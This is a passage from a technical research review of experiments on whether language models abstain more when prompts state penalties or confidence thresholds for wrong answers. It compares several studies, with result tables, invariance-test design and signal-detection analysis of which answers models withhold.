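| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 (λ = 1) | t = 0.75 (λ = 3) | t = 0.9 (λ = 9) |
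|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |

Average abstention across the 12 checkpoints fell by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 6.3) as t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5, whose abstention rose by six points. Abstention in the four models missing from the table changed by three points or less.

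The fall in abstention is stronger evidence against compliance than no change would be, because a model that follows the rule with fixed credences can never abstain less at a higher threshold. The models also had doubtful answers they could have withheld. When Moon converted P(True) into a calibrated probability, 46% of the main checkpoints' answers cleared the threshold at t = 0.5, 17% at t = 0.75 and 4% at t = 0.9. By that estimate, abstention should have risen from 54% to 96%.

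Adding a rule at t = 0.5 raised average abstention from 4% to 24% (first two columns of the table), and making the rule stricter did not raise it further. The models responded to the presence of a rule rather than to the size of the penalty. A comparison of only "no rule" with t = 0.9 would have hidden this, because the rise from 4% to 19% would have looked like a response to the penalty.

### Why the results differ

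The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Questions | What the prompt states | Abstention as the penalty rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | School maths, medicine, science | Points lost for an error | Stays near zero |
| Wang and colleagues | School maths, science, very hard expert questions | Points for each outcome | Barely changes |
| Wu and colleagues | Multiple choice in medicine, science and other subjects | Points for each outcome | Rises, but too little |
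| Kalai and colleagues (2026) | Short facts | Threshold, and credit for abstaining | Rises, but too little |
| Moon | Short facts | Threshold, and credit for abstaining | Falls slightly |

In Kalai and colleagues' template, which Moon reproduces, the prompt for t = 0, where errors carry no penalty, begins "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." At higher thresholds, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t. Moving from t = 0 to t = 0.5 therefore removes the instruction never to abstain as well as adding a penalty, so abstention would probably rise even if the model ignored the number.

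This can't account for the whole rise. Moon reports that the four frontier models also abstained more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75, and those two prompts differ only in the number. A fair test of sensitivity should use comparisons like this one and leave out t = 0.

**Difficulty and type of question.** As explained above, easy questions could partly explain why abstention stayed flat on GSM8K, but not why it did on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models got most answers wrong. Hard questions alone don't make abstention rise with the penalty either. Moon gave his four released models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of the set that Kalai and colleagues used. With no rule in the prompt, the models got only 6–11% of them right, so there were many they could have declined.

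OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of these questions at t = 0.75 and 86% at t = 0.9. Tulu 3 abstained on 24% and 22%, OLMo 2 on 11% and 12%, and SmolLM3 on 18% and 20%. None of the models showed a detectable rise, although 200 questions are too few to rule out a rise of three or four percentage points in some of them. The questions and wording were close to those in the frontier study, so the different outcome is probably due more to the models. Moon cautions that his comparison is not a replication, since the graders and the exact questions differed.

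A model's age does not seem to fully explain whether it responds to a stated penalty, though newer models might be better at following a scoring rule. Wang and colleagues found little response in Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which are smaller relatives of two of the models that Kalai and colleagues used. Moon cites a 2026 experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models, including GPT-4o from 2024, abstained more as the instructed threshold rose.

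Model size fits the pattern better, since the clear rises in abstention come from large models. But some large models don't abstain more as the penalty rises. Mohamadi and colleagues saw no response in large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in Moon's study, neither of the two models with 32 billion parameters abstained more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5.

There is little sign that reasoning models calculate the confidence threshold for answering and compare their own confidence with it, though in principle they could. Mohamadi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner could be among the least responsive of the 11 models they tested, and that some reasoning models became less accurate under higher penalties. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, its decisions matched its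 stated confidence on 12% of questions with thinking and 18% without.

In Moon's figures for OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning version of OLMo 3, abstention rose only because more replies ran out of space before the model finished thinking, and he counted these as abstentions. The abstention rate on 100 questions was 35% at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9. The unfinished replies made up 17 and 22 percentage points of those rates. Without them, abstention fell from 18% to 16%.

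Results for GPT-4o suggest that abstention may depend heavily on whether the prompt states the confidence threshold or only the penalty. If a prompt says only that "a wrong answer loses 3 points", the model has to work out that it should be more than 75% sure before answering. Kalai and colleagues' prompt states the threshold directly. Under Wu and colleagues' point scores, GPT-4o refused at most about 4% of GPQA questions at λ = 8, where the threshold is 89%. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment stated a threshold, and Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when that threshold was only 10%. That rate is probably far too high. The two experiments also used different questions, so the comparison shows only that GPT-4o's abstention rate can vary widely between set-ups.

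Stating the threshold did not help Moon's models, so it can't be enough by itself. The results best fit the explanation that large models respond to an explicit threshold and small ones do not, but that large models often fail to derive a threshold from a list of point values. This is still a conjecture, because none of the five studies gave the same frontier models both kinds of prompt on the same questions. The type of question could also explain some of the difference in results. Current training commonly rewards models for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions and gives nothing for abstaining. Maths and science questions may resemble that training more closely than SimpleQA does, so models may answer them whatever the stated penalty.

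Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override this training. The results from Kalai and colleagues' four models count against a claim this strong, because changing one number in the prompt made the models abstain more. The results do support the weaker claim that, at λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four models would have scored higher by answering nothing.

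## Does the wording of the penalty matter more than its size?

A model that follows the rule should make the same decisions whether the prompt describes the threshold as lost points, credit for abstaining or a required probability. Experimenters can check this with an invariance test, in which they change only the description and see whether the decisions change by more than random variation in the model's replies would explain.

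Suppose a model declines 30% of questions under one description of the penalty and 10% under an equivalent one. At least 20% of its decisions have changed, even though the confidence threshold for answering is the same.

### Four descriptions of a 75% threshold

Moon wrote the rule for t = 0.75 four ways and gave each version to his 12 small checkpoints, with the same 500 short factual questions. The table shows the average share of questions the checkpoints declined.

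| Rule in the prompt | Reply it names | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain if the probability of being correct is below 75%; abstaining counts as 75% correct (original wording) | None | 20% |
| Answer only if more than 75% confident; +1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" if the probability of being correct is below 75%; 1 point if right, 0.75 for "I don't know", 0 if wrong | "I don't know" | 35% |
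| Answer only if more than 75% sure; otherwise abstain | None | 10% |

The highest and lowest rates are 25 percentage points apart. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original wording should have increased abstention, but it lowered it, and by only 5.5 points. Moon always took the most probable next word and each figure averages 6,000 decisions, so random sampling of replies did not cause the 25-point gap.

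The rate for the penalty wording (24%) lies between the rates for the two reward wordings (20% and 35%), so the results don't show that penalties and rewards have different effects. The two reward wordings offer the same credit for abstaining, but their rates differ by 15 percentage points, possibly because only the second specifies a reply ("I don't know"). All four versions also state the 75% figure, so none of them tests whether a model can work out the threshold from points alone.

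There is much less evidence for frontier models, and it suggests instead that wording makes little difference. In the main text of their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues give one sentence, without numbers, to a small ablation (a rerun with one component changed) that used error penalties instead of abstention rewards and "suggested similar performance". Large models may well be less sensitive to wording than Moon's, but similar performance doesn't show that they decline the same questions under both wordings. A model could answer ten questions it had previously declined, decline ten others instead, and still get the same score if it would get equally many right in each set.

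### Naming the reply

Moon also tested prompt changes that were not equivalent wordings of the rule. A model could reasonably abstain more or less in response to them, so they don't test invariance, but they show how much abstention depends on other parts of the prompt. The largest effect came from adding one line after the rule: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At t = 0.75, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The table shows the percentage of questions declined with and without it, for the released models and some of the other open models he tested.

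| Model | t = 0.75, no line | t = 0.5, with line | t = 0.75, with line | t = 0.9, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 70 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 4 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 10 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 20 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36 | 98 or less* | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
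| Phi-4 14B | 16 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 25 | 39 | 41 | 39 |

\* The exact figure is 97%.

With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Average abstention was 93%, which left little room for a rise. The last four models in the table had plenty of room, but their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

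Such high and flat abstention could still be compliant. With the line, the checkpoints switched between answering and abstaining as the threshold changed on only 0.2–7.6% of questions, much as an agent would if almost all its credences were below 0.5. The released OLMo 3 would need a credence below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions, and it got 32% of those 483 right when it had to answer. Moon objects to this reading because the models had better information available. A threshold of 0.5 on calibrated P(True) would have let through 46% of their answers, of which 71% were right, whereas with the line the models answered 7% of questions.

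The line also raised most scores, mainly by getting the models to abstain. At t = 0.75, the 12 checkpoints answered 9% of questions with 84% accuracy and scored 0.008 points above the always-abstain baseline on the reward scale. OLMo 2 32B had been well above that baseline, but the line lowered its score from 0.833 to 0.752 and raised the share of questions it declined from 36% to 98%.

The line both gives the models a phrase for abstaining and restricts the format of the reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects. Two other prompts suggest that the phrase matters more. When he kept the original rule and put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, abstention fell from 20% to 9%. When he removed the rule and told the models only to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, they declined 55% of the questions. They declined 4% with neither the rule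 nor this permission, and 54% with the "I abstain" line alone. Permission to say "I don't know", with no number stated, therefore produced more abstention than any of the four rules that stated a 75% threshold.

The drop in abstention with the brevity instruction may come partly from how the grader codes replies. The grader counts some indecisive replies as abstentions even when they don't explicitly decline to answer, and a reply of a few words leaves less room for indecision. The same instruction also removed most of the abstention that Moon had trained into one model.

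Moon cites two other studies in which the way a prompt offers abstention had a strong effect. Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*, found that adding an "Unknown" option to true/false questions inflated abstention. Like "I abstain", the option adds a reply that the original question did not offer, so some increase is expected. The increase is a fault only where the model declines questions it had good reason to answer.

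*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with no valid option and found that an instruction to abstain affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did. A model that assigns every option zero probability of being correct should abstain at any penalty above zero, so the size of the penalty should make no difference. Weak sensitivity to penalty size therefore counts against a model only if it assigned some probability to at least one option.

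### Rewards against penalties

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger set of payoffs. Its prompts list the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and, in most versions, "I don't know", but never state a threshold. The model must also give a confidence figure and, after "I don't know", a best guess. The full I-CALM prompt adds five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

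Zong and colleagues tested five models on PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified. They ran the full grid of payoffs for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on PopQA's 14,267 questions. Their appendix gives GPT-5 mini's identifier as gpt-5.5, so it is not entirely clear which model they used. The table shows coverage without the five principles. A right answer always earned 1 point, so the threshold is (r + λ)/(1 + λ).

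| Penalty (λ) | Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold (t) | GPT-5 mini coverage | GPT-4o mini coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not stated | 0 if r = 0 | 87.8% | 69.8% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% | 61.3% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 76.4% | 64.8% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| 1 | not stated | 0.5 if r = 0 | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 62.1% |
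| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 61.2% |

Zong and colleagues tested two thresholds under two payoff schemes each, although they did not set out to test invariance. At t = 0.6, GPT-5 mini answered 73.5% of questions when the prompt included only a reward and 68.8% when it included a smaller reward and a penalty. At t = 0.8, it answered 73.7% and 68.2%. The model therefore answered about five percentage points less often when the prompt included a penalty.

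Loss aversion does not explain the gap well, although it would push in this direction. An agent that gives losses double weight would treat a penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining as a threshold of 0.73 instead of 0.6. Zong and colleagues raised the threshold further, from 0.6 to 0.8, by increasing only the reward, and coverage did not fall.

Rescaling the payoffs, which should make no difference, had effects of a similar size. When Zong and colleagues multiplied the payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4 by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the threshold unchanged, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 68.9% to 64.0%, 67.8% and 66.5% respectively. With the five principles in the prompt, it ranged from 50.9% to 58.3%. Independent random variation in single replies would rarely shift an average over 14,267 questions by much more than one percentage point, so the scale of the payoffs does affect how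 often the model answers. Zong and colleagues describe the rescaling as having relatively little impact, which is fair for someone choosing a prompt.

GPT-4o mini comes much closer to passing the invariance test. Its coverage at equal thresholds differed by less than one point in both pairs. But its coverage also hardly changed as the threshold rose, from 62.2% at t = 0.6 to 61.2% at t = 0.9 with a penalty of 1, so its near-invariance may mean only that the numbers had little effect on it.

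### Is the reward more effective than the penalty?

Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100 and concluded that selective answering is far more sensitive to the abstention reward than to the penalty. But equal changes in points can move the threshold by very different amounts, so the claim has to be checked against the rule.

With the starting payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only when its confidence is above (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The threshold would be 0.5 if abstaining earned nothing. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the threshold to 100.4/101, or about 0.994. Raising the abstention reward to 40 makes "I don't know" worth far more than a right answer, so a model should never answer. A calibrated model that gets more than 40% of its answers wrong, as GPT-5 mini did here, should therefore abstain much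 more after either change.

The larger penalty left coverage at 69%. The larger reward lowered it to about 43%, judging by the error rates that Zong and colleagues report. (Coverage started at 69%. Their table of extreme payoffs lists 56%, which is the figure for the prompt with the five principles, but the error rates in the same row match the 69% in the full grid.) At these extremes, the reward had more effect than the penalty, though the model still answered many questions that it should have declined.

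At moderate payoffs the comparison comes out differently. The grid contains three ways of moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Change in the prompt | GPT-5 mini coverage before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add a penalty of 1, keeping the reward at 0.6 | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Raise the reward from 0.2 to 0.6, keeping the penalty at 1 | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Raise the reward from 0.6 to 0.8, with no penalty | 73.5% | 73.7% |

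For the same shift in threshold, adding a penalty lowered coverage by five points, while raising the reward for abstaining had almost no effect. Introducing the reward had a larger effect than increasing it. With a penalty of 1, going from no stated reward to 0.2 lowered coverage by 16 points, and going from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered it by only another four. Moon also interprets the grid as showing that the presence of a reward matters more than its size.

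The first of those steps is hard to interpret because the prompt without a reward doesn't state the score for "I don't know". A model might assume that it earns nothing, or that it counts as a wrong answer. If the model assumes it counts as wrong, the threshold would be zero, and stating a reward of 0.2 would raise it to 0.6. The step from 0.2 to 0.8 has no such ambiguity, and it produced little response even though it raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

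A reward of 40 for saying "I don't know" may work better because it is more than a right answer earns, so a model can choose to abstain without estimating its chance of being right. To respond correctly to a penalty of 100 for wrong answers, it has to judge whether that chance is above 99.4%.

### Wording that leaves the payoffs alone

Other parts of the I-CALM prompt changed coverage more than most changes in payoff did. With payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, adding the five principles lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 69% to 56%. The effect was similar in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (84% to 71%) and much larger in Llama 3 8B (78% to 45%). Adding the 0.4 reward alone had lowered coverage by one percentage point in Gemini and 16 in Llama. The principles don't mention points or thresholds, but a model could reasonably treat them as a sign that errors are more serious than the payoffs indicate.

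The request for a confidence figure had an even larger effect in the opposite direction. When Zong and colleagues removed it from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage, the share of questions it answered, dropped from 56% to 25%. Many experiments ask for confidence to check a model's decisions against it, but the request can change those decisions, so decisions made with and without it should not be treated as the same behaviour.

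Abstention that depends on wording can still be selective. Zong and colleagues used the best guesses that GPT-5 mini gave after "I don't know" to estimate which of its withheld answers would have been right. Adding the five principles led the model to withhold 64% of its wrong answers, up from 48%, and 19% of its right answers, up from 10%. Most of the extra abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong, even though the payoffs had not changed.

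Zong and colleagues also compared the full prompt with a simpler policy that releases the answers with the highest stated confidence, with both answering the same share of questions. They scored each policy by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. They report that I-CALM did 28.7% better on average, but the results varied widely by model: 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini and 78% better for Llama. The evidence that careful wording helps models choose which questions to answer is therefore strong for Llama, modest for Gemini and absent for GPT-5 mini.

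### What a decisive invariance test needs

None of these experiments compares a model's decisions on each question across equivalent wordings of the penalty. A model that declines 24 of 100 questions under each of two wordings may decline the same 24 both times, or it may decline two completely different sets, in which case 48 decisions have changed.

A comparison of single replies is not enough either, because replies to the same prompt also vary. Suppose a model declines a certain question with probability q under one wording and q′ under another. Two replies to the first wording disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and two replies to the second with probability 2q′(1 − q′). One reply to each wording gives a disagreement with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

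(q − q′)².

If a model declines a question 30% of the time under one wording and 60% of the time under another, two replies under different wordings will differ in whether they answer 54% of the time. Two replies under the same wording will differ 45% of the time on average. The excess of 9 percentage points is due to the wording. Averaged over all questions, this excess is zero only if every question has the same chance of being declined under both wordings. Estimating it requires at least two independent replies to each question under each wording.

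An experiment also needs several paraphrases of each description. Results for Moon's two reward wordings differed by 15 points, so a gap of that size between one penalty wording and one reward wording could come from incidental phrasing. The prompts should all name the same reply, ask for the same format, and either all state the threshold or all leave the model to work it out. An experimenter could then check whether results differ more between penalty and reward wordings than among paraphrases of each.

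The same prompts should also include at least two thresholds, far enough apart that many of the model's confidence levels are likely to fall between them. Otherwise a model like GPT-4o mini, which gave nearly the same coverage whatever the payoffs, would appear to understand that the descriptions were equivalent.

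## Do models withhold the answers they are least sure of?

A model might abstain more under a higher penalty for either of two reasons. If it acts on its credences, it withholds its least certain answers first, because those are the first to fall below the threshold for answering. But it might treat the penalty only as a cue to be careful, and decline more questions without picking out the doubtful ones.

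Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions at λ = 1, getting 60 right and 20 wrong. At λ = 9, each answers only 40.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, if it still answered 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% | −1.20 |
| Model A, answering 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | +0.20 |
| Model B, answering 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | −0.60 |

Both models now abstain on 60% of questions, but only Model A scores higher than it would by answering nothing. Model B's accuracy is still 75%, as expected if it had picked the 40 answers to drop at random. Its score improved because giving half as many answers at the same accuracy halves the loss. An improved score therefore doesn't prove that a model used its confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

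The accuracy of the dropped and kept answers is a better test. The threshold rises from 0.5 at λ = 1 to 0.9 at λ = 9, so a model that follows the rule drops answers with credences between 0.5 and 0.9 and keeps those above 0.9. If it is also calibrated, 50–90% of the dropped answers and more than 90% of the kept ones should be right. Model A passes, with 55% of its dropped answers and 95% of its kept ones right. Model B fails because only 75% of its kept answers are right.

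### Caution can be selective

However, a cue to be careful could raise a model's confidence threshold for answering rather than make it abstain at random. The model would then withhold its least confident answers first, even if it ignored the size of the penalty.

This seems to have happened with the five principles that Zong and colleagues added to GPT-5 mini's prompt, which led it to withhold more of its wrong answers (64%, up from 48%) and more of its right ones (19%, up from 10%). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain judgements, can show whether the model became better at choosing or just stricter. It measures how well someone separates two kinds of case by

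d′ = z(share of wrong answers withheld) − z(share of right answers withheld),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example above, d′ is 0 for model B, which dropped half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, and 1.6 for model A. For GPT-5 mini, it works out at 1.23 without the principles and 1.24 with them. The model became stricter, but it was no better or worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

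*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise tasks they should not carry out, found a similar pattern between two generations of DeepSeek models, but this time the shift was towards less abstention. d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the criterion, which measures how readily a model abstains, shifted clearly. By the usual formulas, abstention fell from about 56% to 46% on tasks that called for it, and from about 13% to 8% on tasks that did not.

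If a model withholds the answers it is least certain of, it is using some signal of confidence. To show that the model is also using the stated penalty, an experimenter has to find that the confidence it requires before answering changes by the right amount when the penalty changes.

### Reversals in small open models

Moon checked 1,000 questions at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 for reversals, in which a model declines at one threshold but answers at a higher one. The share of questions with at least one reversal ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across the 12 checkpoints and averaged 13.5%. All three OLMo 3 checkpoints were at 30% or more, and the rest were below 9%.

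A low share of reversals may only reflect that a model almost never abstains and so has few chances to reverse. The released Tulu 3 declined only about 5% of the questions at t = 0.75 but had reversals on 8.2%.

Moon's repeated sampling, with five random replies per question at a threshold of 0.75, suggests how many reversals randomness alone could produce. If the five replies to each question were randomly labeled with five different thresholds, a question with one abstention and four answers would avoid a reversal only if the abstention got the highest threshold, which happens one time in five. With two abstentions, the chance of avoiding a reversal is one in ten. So 80–90% of the questions with mixed decisions would show a reversal, even though all the replies were sampled at the same threshold.

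| Released model | Questions with mixed decisions at one threshold | Reversals expected from random labelling | Reversals found across five thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 55% | 44–50% | 40.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 33% | 26–30% | 7.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 21% | 17–19% | 8.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18% | 14–16% | 2.5% |

OLMo 3 reversed its decisions almost as often as it would have if the threshold had no effect and every doubtful case were decided at random. The comparison is rough because the last column comes from Moon's main runs, which did not use random sampling. In those runs, the prompts differed only in the stated threshold.

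The reversals rule out exact compliance, but they could all come from borderline decisions. If so, they should cluster on questions where the model's confidence is close to its cut-off. If they were instead spread evenly over easy and hard questions, confidence would have little to do with the model's decisions.

### Which answers the small models kept

The models in Moon's study also showed only a weak link between their stated confidence and their decisions to answer or abstain. They answered 6.2 percentage points more often when their confidence was above the threshold than below it (95% interval 2.9 to 9.5), and the difference ranged from −0.9 to 18.6 points across ten checkpoints.

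The models broke the rule in both directions. At t = 0.75, the released OLMo 3 declined 65% of the questions despite stating more than 75% confidence in its answer. At t = 0.9, the SmolLM3 checkpoints answered 34–76% of the questions despite stating less than 90% confidence.

The stated confidence figures may be part of the problem. OLMo 3 gave a confidence of at least 90% for 93% of its answers, so these figures could hardly distinguish one answer from another. P(True), which comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct, did better. A signal's AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUROC of P(True) was between 0.66 and 0.83 for Moon's checkpoints, so these models had usable information about which answers were right.

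It is unclear whether the models made full use of this information when deciding whether to answer. At matched coverage, they withheld on average about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than a rule based on P(True) would have (95% interval 1 to 12). But that average depended heavily on how Moon handled answers that changed between prompts, and individual checkpoints ranged from 19 more to 29 fewer. The figure of 29 fewer came from a version of OLMo 2 that declined only about 3% of questions at t = 0.75, so it is based on few abstentions.

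The prompts with the "I abstain" line provide clearer evidence of selection. With these prompts, the models declined more than 90% of 500 questions. For the few questions they still answered, Moon checked the answers they gave when he forbade abstention. He compared the results with those for the same number of questions chosen by P(True) or at random.

| Threshold (t) | Average number answered | Right, models' own choice | Right, highest P(True) | Right, random choice |
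|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 85% | 89% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 45 | 85% | 87% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 41 | 85% | 87% | 47% |

The answers the models kept were right far more often than a random selection of their answers would have been, and Moon found no clear difference between their selection and selection by P(True) at any threshold. So these models could withhold their weaker answers first. But they kept about the same number of answers at every threshold, with the same accuracy, when they should have answered many more questions at t = 0.5 and been right more than 90% of the time at t = 0.9. The added line made the models withhold answers selectively, but the threshold stated with it had almost no effect.

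### Changing a model's confidence

All of this evidence is correlational. A model might decline obscure questions and also report low confidence in them without one causing the other. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues addressed this in their 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*. According to Moon, they found that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it.

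*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes the intervention as activation steering. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In steering, researchers find a pattern in the activations that goes with some property, add or subtract that pattern while the model is running, and check whether the model's behavior changes. The pattern here came from the probability the model assigned to its answer, after a correction for calibration. Steering with this pattern changed how often the model abstained.

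The *Nature Machine Intelligence* article also reports the instructed-threshold test mentioned earlier. Large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o already abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Under the rule, it should have abstained only when its confidence in its answer was below 10%, which would be oddly low for a multiple-choice question. Kumaran's later paper cites this work as the source of its four-option version of SimpleQA. If the threshold test used those questions too, a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold.

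These findings suggest that a model's confidence helps determine which questions it declines, and that an instruction can shift its cut-off in the right direction. They don't show that the model compares a probability with the stated number.

### Answering first and committing later

In a later paper, Kumaran examined what a model's verbal confidence measures. He split each trial into two phases. In the first, the model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. In the second, it saw its own answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The model rated its confidence before it knew about this choice, so it could not adjust the rating to fit. The prompts stated no penalty.

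He tested four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on the four-option SimpleQA questions and on ten-option science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. On both question sets, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

He measured the model's confidence by its choice among ten verbal labels, by a number from 0 to 100, and by the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, and how much better it separated decisions to answer from decisions to abstain.

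| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Probability of the option letter | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Verbal confidence predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but predicted much better whether the model would withhold it. Four reasoning models showed the same gap in 15 of 16 pairings, with a median of +0.16. The letter probabilities predicted the two outcomes about equally well.

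A gap like this can arise even when a model follows its credences, as Kumaran recognises. Suppose a model's confidence is always either 0.9 or 0.6, equally often, and is perfectly calibrated. If it gives its answer at 0.9 and abstains at 0.6, its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1. But 10% of its answers at 0.9 are wrong and 60% of those at 0.6 are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70. The gap of 0.30 is larger than any in the table, yet the model is doing what it should if the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.9.

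Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that the letter probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention in all eight pairings (median AUROC 0.64) but generally did not predict correctness (median 0.49). He argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither. He concludes that verbal confidence also reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

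That argument works if the noise affects only the report. If the model also acts on the noisy estimate, the noise will predict its decisions. For example, a model might assign credences of 0.9 and 0.5 to two answers that each have a 70% chance of being right. If it gives the first answer and withholds the second, the difference in confidence predicts that choice but not which answer is right. Kumaran's result therefore fits a model with inaccurate credences as well as one with a separate readiness to commit. He grants that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being accurate.

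The link between confidence and decisions looks stronger here than in Moon's study. Model size may be one reason. Another is that Moon used the stated threshold as the dividing line, whereas AUROC does not depend on where a model's cut-off lies. A model that always required 95% confidence would decline many answers it was 80% or 90% sure of, so it would look inconsistent by Moon's measure at t = 0.75, but its decisions would still have a perfect AUROC.

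Kumaran also trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations from just after it had answered, before it received the prompt about committing. They predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Just before the answer, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. The activations also fell into two distinct groups, and the smaller one made up 15.7% of trials, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. Something close to a decision was already present before the model was told that it could abstain.

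He then took the pattern for verbal confidence, removed what it shared with the letter probabilities, and steered the model along what remained. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention more than steering towards high confidence reduced it, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along a pattern specific to the letter probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of confidence seem to influence the decision.

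### Confidence or a sense of difficulty

A model could withhold many of its wrong answers just by recognising hard questions. Questions about obscure facts, such as a little-known footballer's birthplace, are risky for any model. A model that declines them all will avoid many errors, but it will also withhold the few obscure facts it knows.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared 20 frontier models' judgements of whether they were confident, to test whether these judgements reflect what each model knows. If they do, models that differ in confidence should also differ in performance. On factual questions, the models largely shared one ordering from easy to hard and differed mainly in where along it they stopped being confident. Across all six question sets, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed once Moran and Whiting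 removed the questions on which every model agreed.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports slightly more favourable results. It used a game in which a model either answers a question or delegates it, and compared those choices with the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities, after controlling for surface signs of difficulty. Many models seemed to use some internal signal, but the relationship between their choices and their uncertainty stayed below 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This result and Moran and Whiting's can both be right, because theirs concerns the confidence that models state rather than what models do.

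A shared sense of difficulty still helps someone decide whether to trust a model's abstentions, because hard questions produce more errors. It is weaker evidence that the model estimates how likely its own particular answer is to be right. A higher stated penalty could lead the model to withhold answers to the hardest questions first, whether it relies on that estimate or only on difficulty.

### Why confidence can matter when the penalty doesn't

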